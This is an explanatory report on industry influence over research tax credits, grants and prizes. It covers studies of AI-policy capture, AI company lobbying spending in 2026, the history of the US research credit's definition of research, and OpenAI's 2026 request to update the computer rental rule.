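# Industry influence over research tax credits, earmarked grants and prize criteria, and what it means for publicly funded AI safety work

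## Research credits, earmarks, prizes and the idea of capture

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, secure, understandable and controllable, rather than more capable. Companies do much of it, universities and non-profit groups do some, and governments pay for part of it. Governments commonly support research by cutting the taxes of firms that do it, giving money to researchers they choose, or offering prizes for results. Businesses have long influenced the rules for all three.

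Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have more than one interest in those rules. Their safety staff do work that public money could support. Outside researchers depend on the developers for access to models and often for computing power. The developers' engineers are also among the few people who can tell officials which safety problems are urgent or what it costs to study them.

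### Three ways to pay

With a tax credit, the government pays whoever meets a legal definition. The main American example is the research credit in Section 41 of the tax code, which cuts a company's tax bill by a share of its qualified research expenses: wages, supplies, payments to contractors and computer rental, for work that passes several legal tests. In a simplified example with a 10 percent rate, a company with $100 million of qualifying spending cuts its tax bill by $10 million. No official chooses the company or reads a proposal. If Congress then rewrites the definition of eligible spending so that another $50 million of the company's existing costs qualifies, the company gains a further $5 million a year without doing any new research, and every other firm with similar costs gains in proportion.

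With a grant, the government chooses whom to pay. An agency with $20 million for safety research might receive 50 proposals of $2 million each and can fund only ten, however good the others are. A company that wants to affect the result can try to shape the call for proposals, the choice of reviewers or the advice that the agency takes beforehand. Some of that advice comes from advisory panels of outsiders appointed by the government, and US law requires a fair balance of viewpoints on them. With an earmark, there is no competition, because the legislature names the recipient in a spending law, for example by giving $2 million to a particular university laboratory.

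With a prize, the government announces a target and pays whoever reaches it. Say it offers $5 million to the first team whose software spots at least 95 percent of the dishonest answers in a sealed set of 1,000 chatbot conversations. Twenty teams enter and spend $1 million each. Nineteen bear their own costs, so the public gets $20 million of effort for $5 million. Companies can influence a prize through its criteria, meaning the published target and scoring rules. If all 1,000 conversations come from one company's chatbot, that company's engineers start with an advantage. If the threshold is only 80 percent, a method that already exists might win.

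Leverage is how much a company can change the amount, recipients or direction of public money with a given amount of effort. In the tax example, a company that spent $1 million persuading Congress to widen the definition would recover that money in less than three months. A company that persuaded the grant agency to devote its whole call to one favoured problem would direct $20 million, even though it received nothing itself. A company that spent an afternoon giving free advice on how to build the prize's test set might determine which teams can win.

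Public money for AI safety research comes from several separate bodies. In the United States, the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, has run grant programmes on safe machine learning. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, has paid for work on attacks against AI systems and defences against them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, has tested frontier models itself. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does its own research and awards grants, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. The US Treasury also contributes through the research tax credit, which covers a share of the wages of a developer's safety researchers when their work qualifies. No official chooses these projects, and no public record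 identifies them as safety research.

### Lobbying, expertise and capture

Lobbying is paid effort to influence legislators or officials. It is legal, and universities and charities do it as well as companies. US law requires organisations to disclose some of their lobbying. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, a 2024 newsletter article, they must file a form every quarter if they discuss specific laws and regulations with decision makers or their staff.

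Capture occurs when public decisions are lastingly shifted away from the public interest and towards a private one. The idea grew out of the study of regulators. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. Later writers extended the idea to rules that are too weak, and to legislatures and courts as well as agencies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, in which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Tax breaks and grants are forms of state intervention, so the concept also applies to research money, although most writing on AI and capture concerns regulation.

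Dal Bó's wording is too broad to serve as a test, since any successful letter to an official would meet it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more narrowly, as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, hard lobbying that leads to a policy that benefits the public is not capture, and neither is a bad policy that industry had no part in.

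That leaves plenty of room for ordinary participation. An official who drafts a tax definition needs to know how AI laboratories spend their money, and a company that explains this is helping the official. But the company also has an interest in what the definition says. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials to speak. They gave useful, expert information "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals". *Law Proofing the Future* describes the same problem in AI, where policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the matter.

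Capture also does not require anyone to break a law or take a bribe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point and adds that the regulated industry is only one of the groups that might capture an AI regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have something to lose from AI and therefore have reasons to lobby. Some groups already spend heavily on lobbying. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Non-corporate groups, especially universities, also seek research money, so a programme free of AI developers' influence could still end up serving another group's private interest.

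The public interest is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and heard 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, far more than any other goal. A research subsidy raises the same difficulty. Someone who thinks the country needs more AI research of every kind will regard a generous credit as good policy, while someone who wants safety work in particular may see it as paying companies for what they would have done anyway.

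### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had seen corporate influence, because much of it happens in private. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes and one of them with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, staff of American think tanks and advocacy groups, grantmakers from a philanthropic foundation, and four people from organisations in the European Union and Britain. Nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time took part. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, asked whether any were missing, and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two other team members coded the transcripts independently.

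Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials think about and in what terms, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. One think-tank expert said that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting". Advocacy, or direct contact with policymakers through private meetings, panels and dinners, came up in 13. Influence through academia came up in ten, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. The social and technical standing of AI executives and influence through the media each came up in seven. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel at the time, and election spending in 2026 has probably made that finding out of date.

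The study was about regulation, but several of these channels also apply to research funding. Wei and colleagues classify companies' determining the metrics for safety or fairness as agenda-setting, and a prize needs such a metric. An agency that relies on a developer's account of what experiments cost is exposed to selective information. The interviewees described university laboratories that take company money and depend on company computing. One feared this would yield "research that would be useful to the player that has that infrastructure". Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding as a remedy for academic capture. Public grants are an obvious source of such funding, but they would be a poor remedy if companies had shaped them too.

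Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none; only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The counts need some care because the sample was small and not random, and the experts were responding to a ready-made list, which made channels easier to mention. A channel that 15 people mention is one that experts notice, but it may not be the one that changes the most decisions. Wei and colleagues also left out influence that benefits the public, so the study can't be used to weigh the harm of industry involvement against its value.

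### What 100 news articles can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, with 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions; conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to companies or own shares in them; market influence; evasion of the law; and influence over knowledge and public debate, which includes company funding of research. The team built the list from earlier literature and ten months of weekly expert discussions, then checked it against 100 news articles.

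The team drew 25 articles at random from 100 news stories that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. To find the other 75, it searched Google News around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by words in the title and by relevance, and sampled from the 181 that remained. Two people read each article and marked every mechanism they saw. They found 249 instances in all, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories.

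Those figures are less alarming than they look. The 25 forum articles were included because they dealt with the subject, so it is no surprise that every one of them contained a mechanism. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles (ten) but 3 percent of the Reuters articles (two), which shows how much the selection matters. Labelling the articles also took judgement. Before comparing notes, the two readers of each article had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is reasonable for a new set of categories, but another team might settle them differently.

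The sample does show that these mechanisms appear in mainstream reporting and that several often occur together. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure the extent of capture, and that their results do not show its effect on regulation. Wei and colleagues define capture in two parts, and an instance in this count meets at most one of them, because nobody checked whether the policy that followed was against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues' call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency therefore goes further than their data.

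The catalogue includes companies that pay for research, but none of its 27 mechanisms covers companies that collect public money for research or help decide who gets it. According to the catalogue, articles in which a government had adopted the industry's framing most often contained arguments about competitiveness, which are also standard arguments for research subsidies.

### What the developers spend

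The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, reviewed federal lobbying disclosures for July to September 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives a total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the chipmaker that supplies much of the industry. That was up 22 percent from the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent from a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

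*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives a third-quarter figure for Meta. The most recent company-by-company figures for the others cover April to June and come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's rank comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying | Quarter of 2026 | Source |
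|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Third | Gold |
| Google | $3.57 million | Second | Axios |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | Second | Axios |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Second | Axios |
| Nvidia | Less than Anthropic | Second | Stan |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | About $7.5 million | Third | POGO |

The combined figure does not match the separate ones. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, but the press figures allow at most about $5.2 million. The two counts must use different methods, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

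Lobbying spending has grown mostly at the newer companies. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta and Google have long spent more, and their spending has barely changed. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put it at $5.8 million and $3.6 million respectively in the third quarter of 2025. All these sums are small compared with election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, none of which appears in the lobbying totals.

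The companies' positions vary and some favour more oversight, according to POGO, so their combined spending should not be treated as the budget of a single campaign. In the second quarter Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, while OpenAI disclosed work on copyright, cloud computing and privacy. Meta listed children's online safety first. In the midterm elections, political committees backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have tried to block state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The companies also have different interests in research funding. A profitable company such as Google can use a tax credit at once, whereas a loss-making one may have to save it for later years. Nvidia gains from any subsidy that leads others to buy more chips.

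Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the lobbying is as much about winning a supportive industrial policy as about deterring regulation, according to a story summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. Credits and grants would be natural parts of such a policy, but lobbying disclosures seldom reveal whether a company lobbied for a particular credit or grant. The forms list the issues lobbied on and the offices contacted, but they give one total for the quarter rather than a figure for each issue. Henshall (2024) noted that even the total spent on AI lobbying is unknown.

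Anthropic's second-quarter filing, for example, is unusually specific in listing lobbying on funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science. It also records contact with the Treasury, but the Treasury handles sanctions and bank oversight as well as tax regulations, so the contact alone is not evidence of lobbying on the research credit. Some of the most relevant conversations never appear in filings, because the disclosure law exempts what people say as members of federal advisory panels, testimony to Congress, and replies to official calls for public comments.

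### Five questions for each case

The spending totals show little about particular programmes, so each programme's decision-making process is better evidence. The same five questions apply to credits, grants and prizes.

1. **Which decision is open to influence?** It might be a definition in tax law, the topic of a grant call, the name in an earmark or the scoring rule of a prize.
2. **Who takes it?** A congressional committee, a Treasury lawyer and a panel of prize judges know different things about AI and answer to different people.
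3. **Who else takes part?** Rival companies, universities and critics can challenge a self-serving claim, provided they hear it in time and have the information to test it.
4. **Can the developer collect the money, or only steer it?** A company that collects has an obvious motive. One that steers may get research on its own models at public expense without ever appearing among the recipients.
5. **How long does the decision last?** An earmark usually belongs to one year's budget and a prize ends with the award. A tax definition can stand for decades, and the firms that benefit from it have every reason to defend it.

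## How business shaped the US tax definition of research

Congress's tax estimators expect the research credit to cost the government $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, making it the second-largest corporate tax break. Large companies receive most of the money. In 2013, the latest year with such figures, corporations with receipts of $250 million or more made 14 percent of the claims and received 85 percent of the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). Since the 1980s, companies have argued with Congress, the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) over the wording of the definition that determines which spending qualifies.

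### What counts as research

A company must pass a four-part test for each product, process or piece of software for which it claims the research tax credit. The test's current wording comes from the IRS's final regulations, *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2004).

1. The spending is a research cost "in the experimental or laboratory sense", the standard that tax law uses for deducting research costs.
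2. The work seeks technological information, which means that it relies on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
3. The company intends to use the information in a new or improved product, process or other part of its business.
4. At least 80 percent of the research activities belong to a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

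To show a process of experimentation, the company must identify an uncertainty and at least one way to resolve it, then evaluate that option by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. In one IRS example, a carmaker wants a lower bonnet but does not know how to keep enough air flowing to the engine, so it models and tests several designs. That work makes up 85 percent of its activities in updating the car, so the other 15 percent can also count if it meets the remaining conditions. A manufacturer cannot claim the credit for surveying its customers about shades of green paint, because research into style and taste does not qualify.

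The law also excludes research after commercial production has begun, adapting a product to one customer's needs, copying an existing product, market surveys, management studies, routine quality checks, research outside the United States and research in the social sciences. A company can't claim for research that somebody else funds through a grant or contract. Software that a company writes for its own use must meet a stricter test.

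An AI developer that compares three training methods to make a chatbot give fewer false answers would probably qualify, since reliability is a listed purpose. A study of how the chatbot changes its users' political opinions would probably not qualify, because it is social science. Work to make the chatbot faster qualifies on the same terms as work to make it safer, so some people have proposed a separate credit for safety.

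### From spending to credit

A company adds up its qualified research expenses, including the computer rental that OpenAI asked the government about in 2026, and chooses one of two methods to calculate its credit. The regular method pays 20 percent of the expenses above a base amount. The base is a fixed percentage of the company's average gross receipts over the previous four years, but it cannot be less than half of the current year's expenses. That minimum applies to nearly all companies, so the Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate at 10 percent.

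The alternative simplified credit is more popular. In 2014 corporations claimed $7.8 billion this way, 73 percent more than under the regular method. Its formula is:

Credit = 14% × (Q − ½ × A)

The credit is 14 percent of the amount by which a company's qualified research expenses this year exceed half their average over the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year on qualified research gets 14 percent of $50 million, or $7 million. If a company had no qualified expenses in at least one of those three years, its credit is 6 percent of this year's expenses.

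Extra spending today raises A in each of the next three years. An additional $10 million earns $1.4 million immediately but costs the company about $233,000 in each of those years, leaving $700,000, or 7 percent. The true rate is a little higher because the later losses are worth less in today's money, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at about 8 percent.

The formula also limits what a company gains from a wider definition. A company that claims a new kind of cost must count the same kind of cost in its base years. The Treasury gives an example for the regular method in the Federal Register (2001). Under the simplified formula, if a change in the law made another $50 million a year of a company's existing costs eligible, the company would gain 14 percent of $25 million, or $3.5 million a year, once it had recounted the earlier years.

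### A broad start and a narrowing

Congress created a temporary 25 percent research tax credit in 1981. It took the definition of research from Section 174 of the tax code, which already let companies deduct research costs, and added three exclusions. In *Research tax credit regulations*, an article that argues the business side, Shanahan notes that Congress did not adopt the narrower definitions in earlier versions of the bill. The Section 174 wording covered most ordinary product development in industry.

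Claims soon came from other trades as well. At hearings in 1984, members of Congress and Treasury officials complained about fast-food restaurants, fashion designers and hair stylists claiming the credit, and worried that it might pay for the development of a "Chicken McNugget". The Treasury urged Congress to aim the credit at "truly innovative research". Congress narrowed the definition in the 1986 tax reform, adding the requirements of technological information and a process of experimentation, along with most of today's exclusions. Congressional committees explained that some taxpayers had been claiming the credit for "virtually any expenses relating to product development".

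However, the new law required a company to do its research "for the purpose of discovering information", and Congress did not define "discovering". It could mean finding out something the company itself did not know, or something new to the whole field. The difference mattered a great deal to firms that improve products by methods their competitors already understand. The Treasury did not propose a general definition until December 1998.

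### The discovery test

In 1998 the Treasury proposed the stricter definition, under which research had to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals in the field. Companies called this the discovery test and fought it for three years.

The Tax Executives Institute, an association of corporate tax officers from 2,800 companies, filed comments in March 1999 and twice more after the final rules appeared. Staff at Kimberly-Clark and Ford contributed much of the last set, according to the Institute's *Comments on proposed regulations relating to the credit for increasing research activities* (2002). A lawyer for smaller firms told the Treasury, in a letter excerpted in Tax Notes' *Attorney Urges Treasury Not to Adopt Proposed Research Credit Regs*, that she had applied the proposal to her clients with annual receipts of $5 million to $50 million, including makers of computer chips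 and plastic bags, and that none would qualify.

Meanwhile, a business alliance called the R&D Credit Coalition was asking for a permanent credit. Its chair, Bill Sample, a senior tax director at Microsoft, appeared before a House panel in September 2000 alongside a representative of IBM (Tax Notes, *Unofficial Transcript of Second day of W&M Oversight Panel Hearing on Code*, 2000). Congress had already taken up the companies' complaint about the definition. When it extended the credit in 1999, House and Senate negotiators urged the Treasury to consider the comments carefully, "particularly regarding the 'common knowledge' standard". They added that information could count as new if it was "new to the taxpayer" and not freely available to the public.

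The Treasury kept the test anyway. It published final regulations on 3 January 2001, 17 days before President Clinton left office. Its explanation in the Federal Register relied on the 1986 committee reports and three recent court decisions that had applied a discovery requirement. In one of its examples, a manufacturer wants to make a better widget from a material it has never used. The work earns no credit if skilled professionals could have learned how to use the material from a reasonable search of existing knowledge, even if the manufacturer itself did not know how. In another example, a builder that works out how to make a stronger bridge may qualify even though a rival has already done it, provided the rival kept its method secret.

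The Treasury had made several concessions by then. It defined common knowledge as what a reasonable investigation would find, and it accepted a patent as conclusive proof of discovery. Companies had complained that they would have to prove a negative, so the Treasury granted a presumption in favour of any company that recorded early in a project why it expected to learn something new. The IRS would then have to rebut that presumption. Most of the comments that the Treasury answered in this document had asked for a wider credit or less paperwork, and many succeeded in part.

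### Suspension and reversal

The new Bush administration suspended the rules on 31 January 2001, four weeks after their publication. The IRS announced a review in *Comments on Research Credit Regulations* (2001), promising to reconsider every comment already submitted and inviting more. In the meantime, companies could rely on the January rules and so use any concession that helped them. The Treasury promised that the revised rules would generally take effect no earlier than the end of the review.

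In December 2001 the Treasury proposed to drop the test. Paul O'Neill, the Treasury secretary, said this would "make it easier for businesses to qualify for the credit". *Treasury Issues Research Credit Regulations*, the department's press release, called the test the greatest single source of controversy between taxpayers and the IRS, and acknowledged that taxpayers had "strongly criticized" the January rules.

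In December 2001, the Treasury reversed the legal explanation it had given that January. It had originally cited a footnote in the 1986 negotiators' report, about research meant to "expand or refine existing principles of computer science", as support for the discovery test. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2001) described the same footnote as only an example of work that clearly qualified. It also accepted commentators' argument that Congress, worried about hair stylists and restaurants during the 1984 hearings, had wanted to exclude non-technological research rather than engineers' modest discoveries.

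The final version appeared on 2 January 2004 and applied to tax years ending on or after 31 December 2003. The IRS stated that a company does not have to seek knowledge beyond what professionals in its field already share.

| Point | January 2001 rules | Final rules, January 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | To obtain knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" | "to eliminate uncertainty concerning the development or improvement of a business component" |
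| Whose knowledge is the baseline | The field's, after a reasonable investigation | The company's, judged by "the information available to the taxpayer" |
| Method known but design uncertain | Not a process of experimentation | Can be a process of experimentation |
| Special records | A written account of the project's questions, made before or early in the work | None beyond ordinary tax records |

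The change in the second row made the largest difference. Suppose a developer adapts a published method for detecting deceptive answers to its own model. Under the January 2001 rules, an auditor could have asked whether skilled researchers already knew how to do that. Under the 2004 rules, the developer can qualify if it does not know the right design for its own system and tests its options properly. Public funding that uses this kind of definition pays for spreading known safety techniques as well as inventing new ones.

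Business got only part of what it asked for. The Treasury kept the 80 percent rule and refused to accept a patent as proof of all four parts of the test. It also kept a broad definition of gross receipts, which companies disliked because it can raise the base amount. But it removed a phrase from the 2001 proposal that denied the credit where the answer was "readily discernible and applicable", after commentators warned that the IRS might use those words to bring back the discovery test.

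### Was the test worth keeping?

Businesses had a serious argument that a credit can only encourage research if a company can predict, when it plans a project, that it will receive the credit. Under the discovery test, eligibility depended on an auditor's view of what a whole profession ought to know, and the auditor might have little training in the field. Shanahan warned that IRS agents would challenge ordinary product development and that companies might move research abroad. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit raises research spending by 8.6 to 34.3 percent compared with immediate deduction alone, depending on how strongly companies respond to cost.

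Some of the business claims went too far. Shanahan predicted that research departments would spend "the bulk of their time" on red tape, but the Treasury had estimated that the new record-keeping would take each company an average of an hour and a half a year. That estimate may have been too low, but not by enough to make the prediction plausible. The lawyer who said all her clients would fail was commenting on the 1998 proposal, before the Treasury softened it, and her clients had money at stake.

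Evan Wamsley, a recent law graduate with no evident stake in the result, made the best defence of the test in *Writer Sends Copy of Article on Final Research Credit Regs* (2001). Governments subsidise research because other firms and the public share the benefits, which economists call spillovers. Wamsley argued that research that adds to a field's knowledge creates larger spillovers than research that only brings one company up to date. It is also riskier, so a company is less likely to do it without help. He thought the January concessions had dealt with the worst of the paperwork and wanted the Treasury to keep the test.

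According to the Congressional Research Service, the returns to society from research are typically two to four times the private returns, which would justify a more generous credit than the present one. But those figures cover research as a whole, so they do not settle the 2001 dispute over which research to pay for. The Treasury could have estimated the effect of removing the test, but it removed it without publishing a full assessment of costs and benefits. No such assessment was required, because the Treasury had classified both the January 2001 rules and their replacement as not significant.

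Citizens for Tax Justice, a campaign group critical of corporate tax breaks, blamed lobbying. Its director, Robert McIntyre, wrote to the Treasury that Mark Weinberger, the official who had proposed the reversal, had a "gross conflict of interest" because of his ties to the accounting firm Ernst & Young and his past lobbying on the credit (CTJ 2002). No official finding supported this accusation. McIntyre's argument that the new rules contradicted the 1986 law and the courts' reading of it was stronger, because the Treasury had held the same view in January 2001.

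Even so, business influence on the outcome is well documented. The Treasury wrote that it had opened the review in response to taxpayers' concerns, and the final wording closely follows their main argument. A change of administration and the 1999 request from Congress also helped. Whether this was capture depends on whether the public lost by it, and there is little evidence on that. The Tax Executives Institute and its allies made much of their case in replies to official calls for comments, which lobbying disclosures don't cover.

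### Software for a company's own use

Congress was especially suspicious of software that a company writes for its own use, and in 1986 it excluded such software from the credit unless the Treasury made exceptions. The negotiators had in mind programs for general administration and for services such as accounting, consulting and banking, where the customer is not buying computing. To qualify, the software had to be innovative, involve significant economic risk and have no equivalent on the market. The Treasury justified a demanding standard with the example of a firm that replaces handwritten stock records with ordinary inventory software, which makes the firm far faster but teaches nobody else anything.

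Service companies wanted a narrower exclusion. Several commentators asked the Treasury to exempt any software that delivers a service to customers or has a screen that customers use. In 1999 congressional negotiators supported them in part, saying that software should not count as internal "solely because" it supports a service. Under the January 2001 rules, as set out in the Federal Register, the test depended on what the customer was paying for. A company selling computer services could claim the credit under the ordinary test, while a bank with similar software had to meet the stricter one unless the software gave customers a feature that no competitor offered.

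Shanahan called that distinction arbitrary, and the Tax Executives Institute was still asking for changes in 2002. The Treasury left the subject out of the 2004 rules. It settled the main question in October 2016, 30 years after Congress had raised it, by limiting the stricter test to software for general administrative functions such as finance, personnel and support services. The test generally doesn't apply to software that outsiders use to deal with a company. This was close to what the service companies had wanted in the 1990s.

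Frontier developers have less trouble with this rule than banks had, because a chatbot sold to customers is not an internal tool. The 2001 rules also exempted software that a company writes for its own qualified research, and that exemption could cover a program that helps safety researchers inspect a model.

### The fight over immediate deduction

Companies can also deduct much of the same spending from their taxable income, whereas the credit reduces the tax bill itself. For decades they could deduct research costs in the year they paid them. Starting in 2022, the 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction over five years for domestic research and 15 years for foreign research.

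The change could make a company owe tax in a year when it made no profit. A company with $100 million of revenue that spends all of it on domestic research has no taxable income under immediate deduction. If it can deduct only a fifth of the cost in the first year, it has $80 million of taxable income and owes $16.8 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. The actual first-year deduction was even smaller, because the law treated all spending as if it had begun in the middle of the year. The company would deduct the rest in later years, but a young firm might not have the cash to pay the tax in the meantime.

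The R&D Coalition, an alliance of companies and trade associations, campaigned for years to reverse the rule. In January 2024, the House passed a bill containing a temporary fix by 357 votes to 70, with support from both parties, but it stalled in the Senate. Congress restored immediate deduction for domestic research in the tax law of July 2025 and let companies speed up their remaining deductions for 2022 to 2024. Companies still had to spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years.

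The 2025 switch back from spreading deductions probably has a modest effect on new research. The 2017 law had, perhaps by accident, let companies keep the full credit without reducing their deductions, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that this offset 44 percent of the harm from spreading. The 2025 law removed that advantage. Going by the agency's figures, the net effect of the switch was to lower the cost of a research investment by 2.5 percent. Given the agency's range of estimates for how companies respond, that would raise research spending by 2.5 to 10 percent.

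The newly released deductions for earlier research led to another dispute, over the minimum tax that Congress created in 2022. Under that tax, corporations with more than $1 billion in profits must pay at least 15 percent of the income they report to shareholders, with some adjustments. Companies had already recorded their earlier research as a cost in their accounts, so the deductions lowered their ordinary tax but not this minimum. They asked the Treasury to let the deductions count against the minimum tax too. Qualcomm, a chipmaker, had taken a $5.7 billion charge because of the minimum tax. Its head of tax, Roberta Swanson, was among the corporate officials who publicly urged the Treasury to act, as Bloomberg Tax's *Companies Eager for Treasury Fix on R&D Costs, Book-Income Tax* (2026) reported.

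Senator Elizabeth Warren and eight colleagues in Congress objected to the proposed relief in a letter published by her office (2025). They argued that a tax break for research already done cannot encourage any research, and that the minimum tax exists to stop large deductions from wiping out a profitable company's tax bill. They cited estimates that companies could speed up $67 billion of deductions in 2026 and that Amazon alone could bring forward $22.7 billion in 2025. The companies would have received these deductions later anyway, so the figures are not the amount of tax saved. The letter also quoted the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which had called the relief "an unlegislated tax cut".

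The companies could fairly complain that the minimum tax was taking back part of the benefit of the faster deductions Congress had voted for in 2025. But the critics had a good answer, which was that Congress could have changed the minimum tax in the same bill and didn't. Warren's group asked the Treasury to name the companies and associations that had lobbied it, list their meetings with officials, and promise public consultation before any change. By the end of March 2026 the Treasury had changed its guidance in the companies' favour.

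### What a lobbying dollar returned in 2004

The best-known estimate of what companies earn from lobbying on tax comes from a different tax break. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, 2009) studied a tax holiday that Congress granted in 2004, which let American companies bring home foreign profits at an effective rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The researchers used audited financial statements to find out how much each company had brought home and calculated the tax it saved. They then compared the savings of 93 companies that had lobbied on the law with their spending on that lobbying.

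The companies had spent about $283 million and saved about $62.5 billion, a return of more than $220 for every dollar. The figure is now a standard illustration of the power of lobbying, but it assumes that Congress would certainly not have passed the tax holiday without it. If lobbying had raised the chance of passage by ten percentage points, the expected return would have been $22 per dollar. The calculation also assumes that companies would otherwise have paid 35 percent, although many would have left the money abroad and paid nothing for the time being. Finally, the figure comes from a successful campaign. An average return on tax lobbying would have to include failures, such as the three years in which companies lobbied unsuccessfully to restore the research deduction.

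The research credit differs from the tax holiday in ways that should lower the return to any one company. A wider definition benefits thousands of firms, including those that contributed nothing to the campaign, and the formula gives back only a few cents for each newly eligible dollar. But the holiday ended after a short period, while companies have been claiming the credit under the 2004 wording for more than 20 years. Companies also have to keep doing research to collect the credit, whereas the holiday rewarded profits they had already earned. The deductions released in 2025 for research done in 2022 to 2024 were closer to the holiday in that respect.

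## OpenAI's 2026 request on computing costs in the research credit

In mid-June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to update a 1989 rule that limits when a company can claim the research credit for renting computers. The rule mattered little when rented computing was a small part of most research budgets, but rented computing is now one of the largest costs for a frontier developer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in court in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). Much of that pays for answering customers' questions, which is not research, but the rest could still produce a very large claim.

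### The computer rental rule

When Congress created the research credit in 1981, companies could count payments for the use of almost any equipment in their research. In 1986 Congress limited this to computers. *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, an article by KPMG staff in The Tax Adviser, explains that Congress kept computers because they were large and expensive, and it wanted to help small businesses that could not afford their own. Congress left the details to the Treasury, which set three conditions in 1989.

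1. Someone other than the company owns and operates the computer.
2. The computer is off the company's premises.
3. The company is not the computer's "primary user".

Rent that meets these conditions counts in full. By comparison, a company can count only 65 percent of what it pays outside contractors for research, as Compute Law Blog notes.

The Treasury has not revised the conditions since, and nobody has defined "computer" or "primary user" for the credit. The IRS's guide for its auditors, dated June 2025, only repeats the words of the statute. The 1989 regulation mentions "time-sharing", a common arrangement in the 1960s and 1970s in which many people used one central machine from separate terminals. A small firm that bought a few hours a week on such a machine would easily have met all three conditions.

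### Why reserved capacity may fail

A cloud customer can take whatever machines are available or reserve some for its own use. Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so developers often reserve machines.

Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 chips for a year in a data centre that holds 100,000. The provider owns and runs the chips on its own site, so the developer meets the first two conditions. The third depends on whether the computer is each server or the whole data centre, and the regulation gives no reason to prefer either reading. If each server is a computer, the developer is the only user of every server it rents and can claim none of the rent. If the whole data centre is the computer, the developer uses a tenth of it and can claim all the rent that relates to research.

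Customers who share machines have trouble proving that they qualify. The KPMG team in The Tax Adviser assumes that a primary user is one with more than half of the use. To check this, a company might have to find out from the provider which servers ran its work and who else used them. The team also says that a company that leases specialised research software but keeps it on its own servers for security may fail the first two conditions, even if it could not have afforded to write the software itself. KPMG advises companies on their taxes, so its clients would gain from a looser rule, but the gaps it points to are in the text.

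### What OpenAI asked for

Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, described the request on 23 June in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). He says OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule, which implies that it objected to the rule's age. Leahey does not give the wording OpenAI wanted or estimate what it would cost, and the detailed arguments in the column are his own. The change could therefore be anything from confirming that a customer who reserves some of the chips in a shared data centre can still claim the credit, to dropping the primary user condition altogether, which would allow claims for rent on a whole campus built for one tenant.

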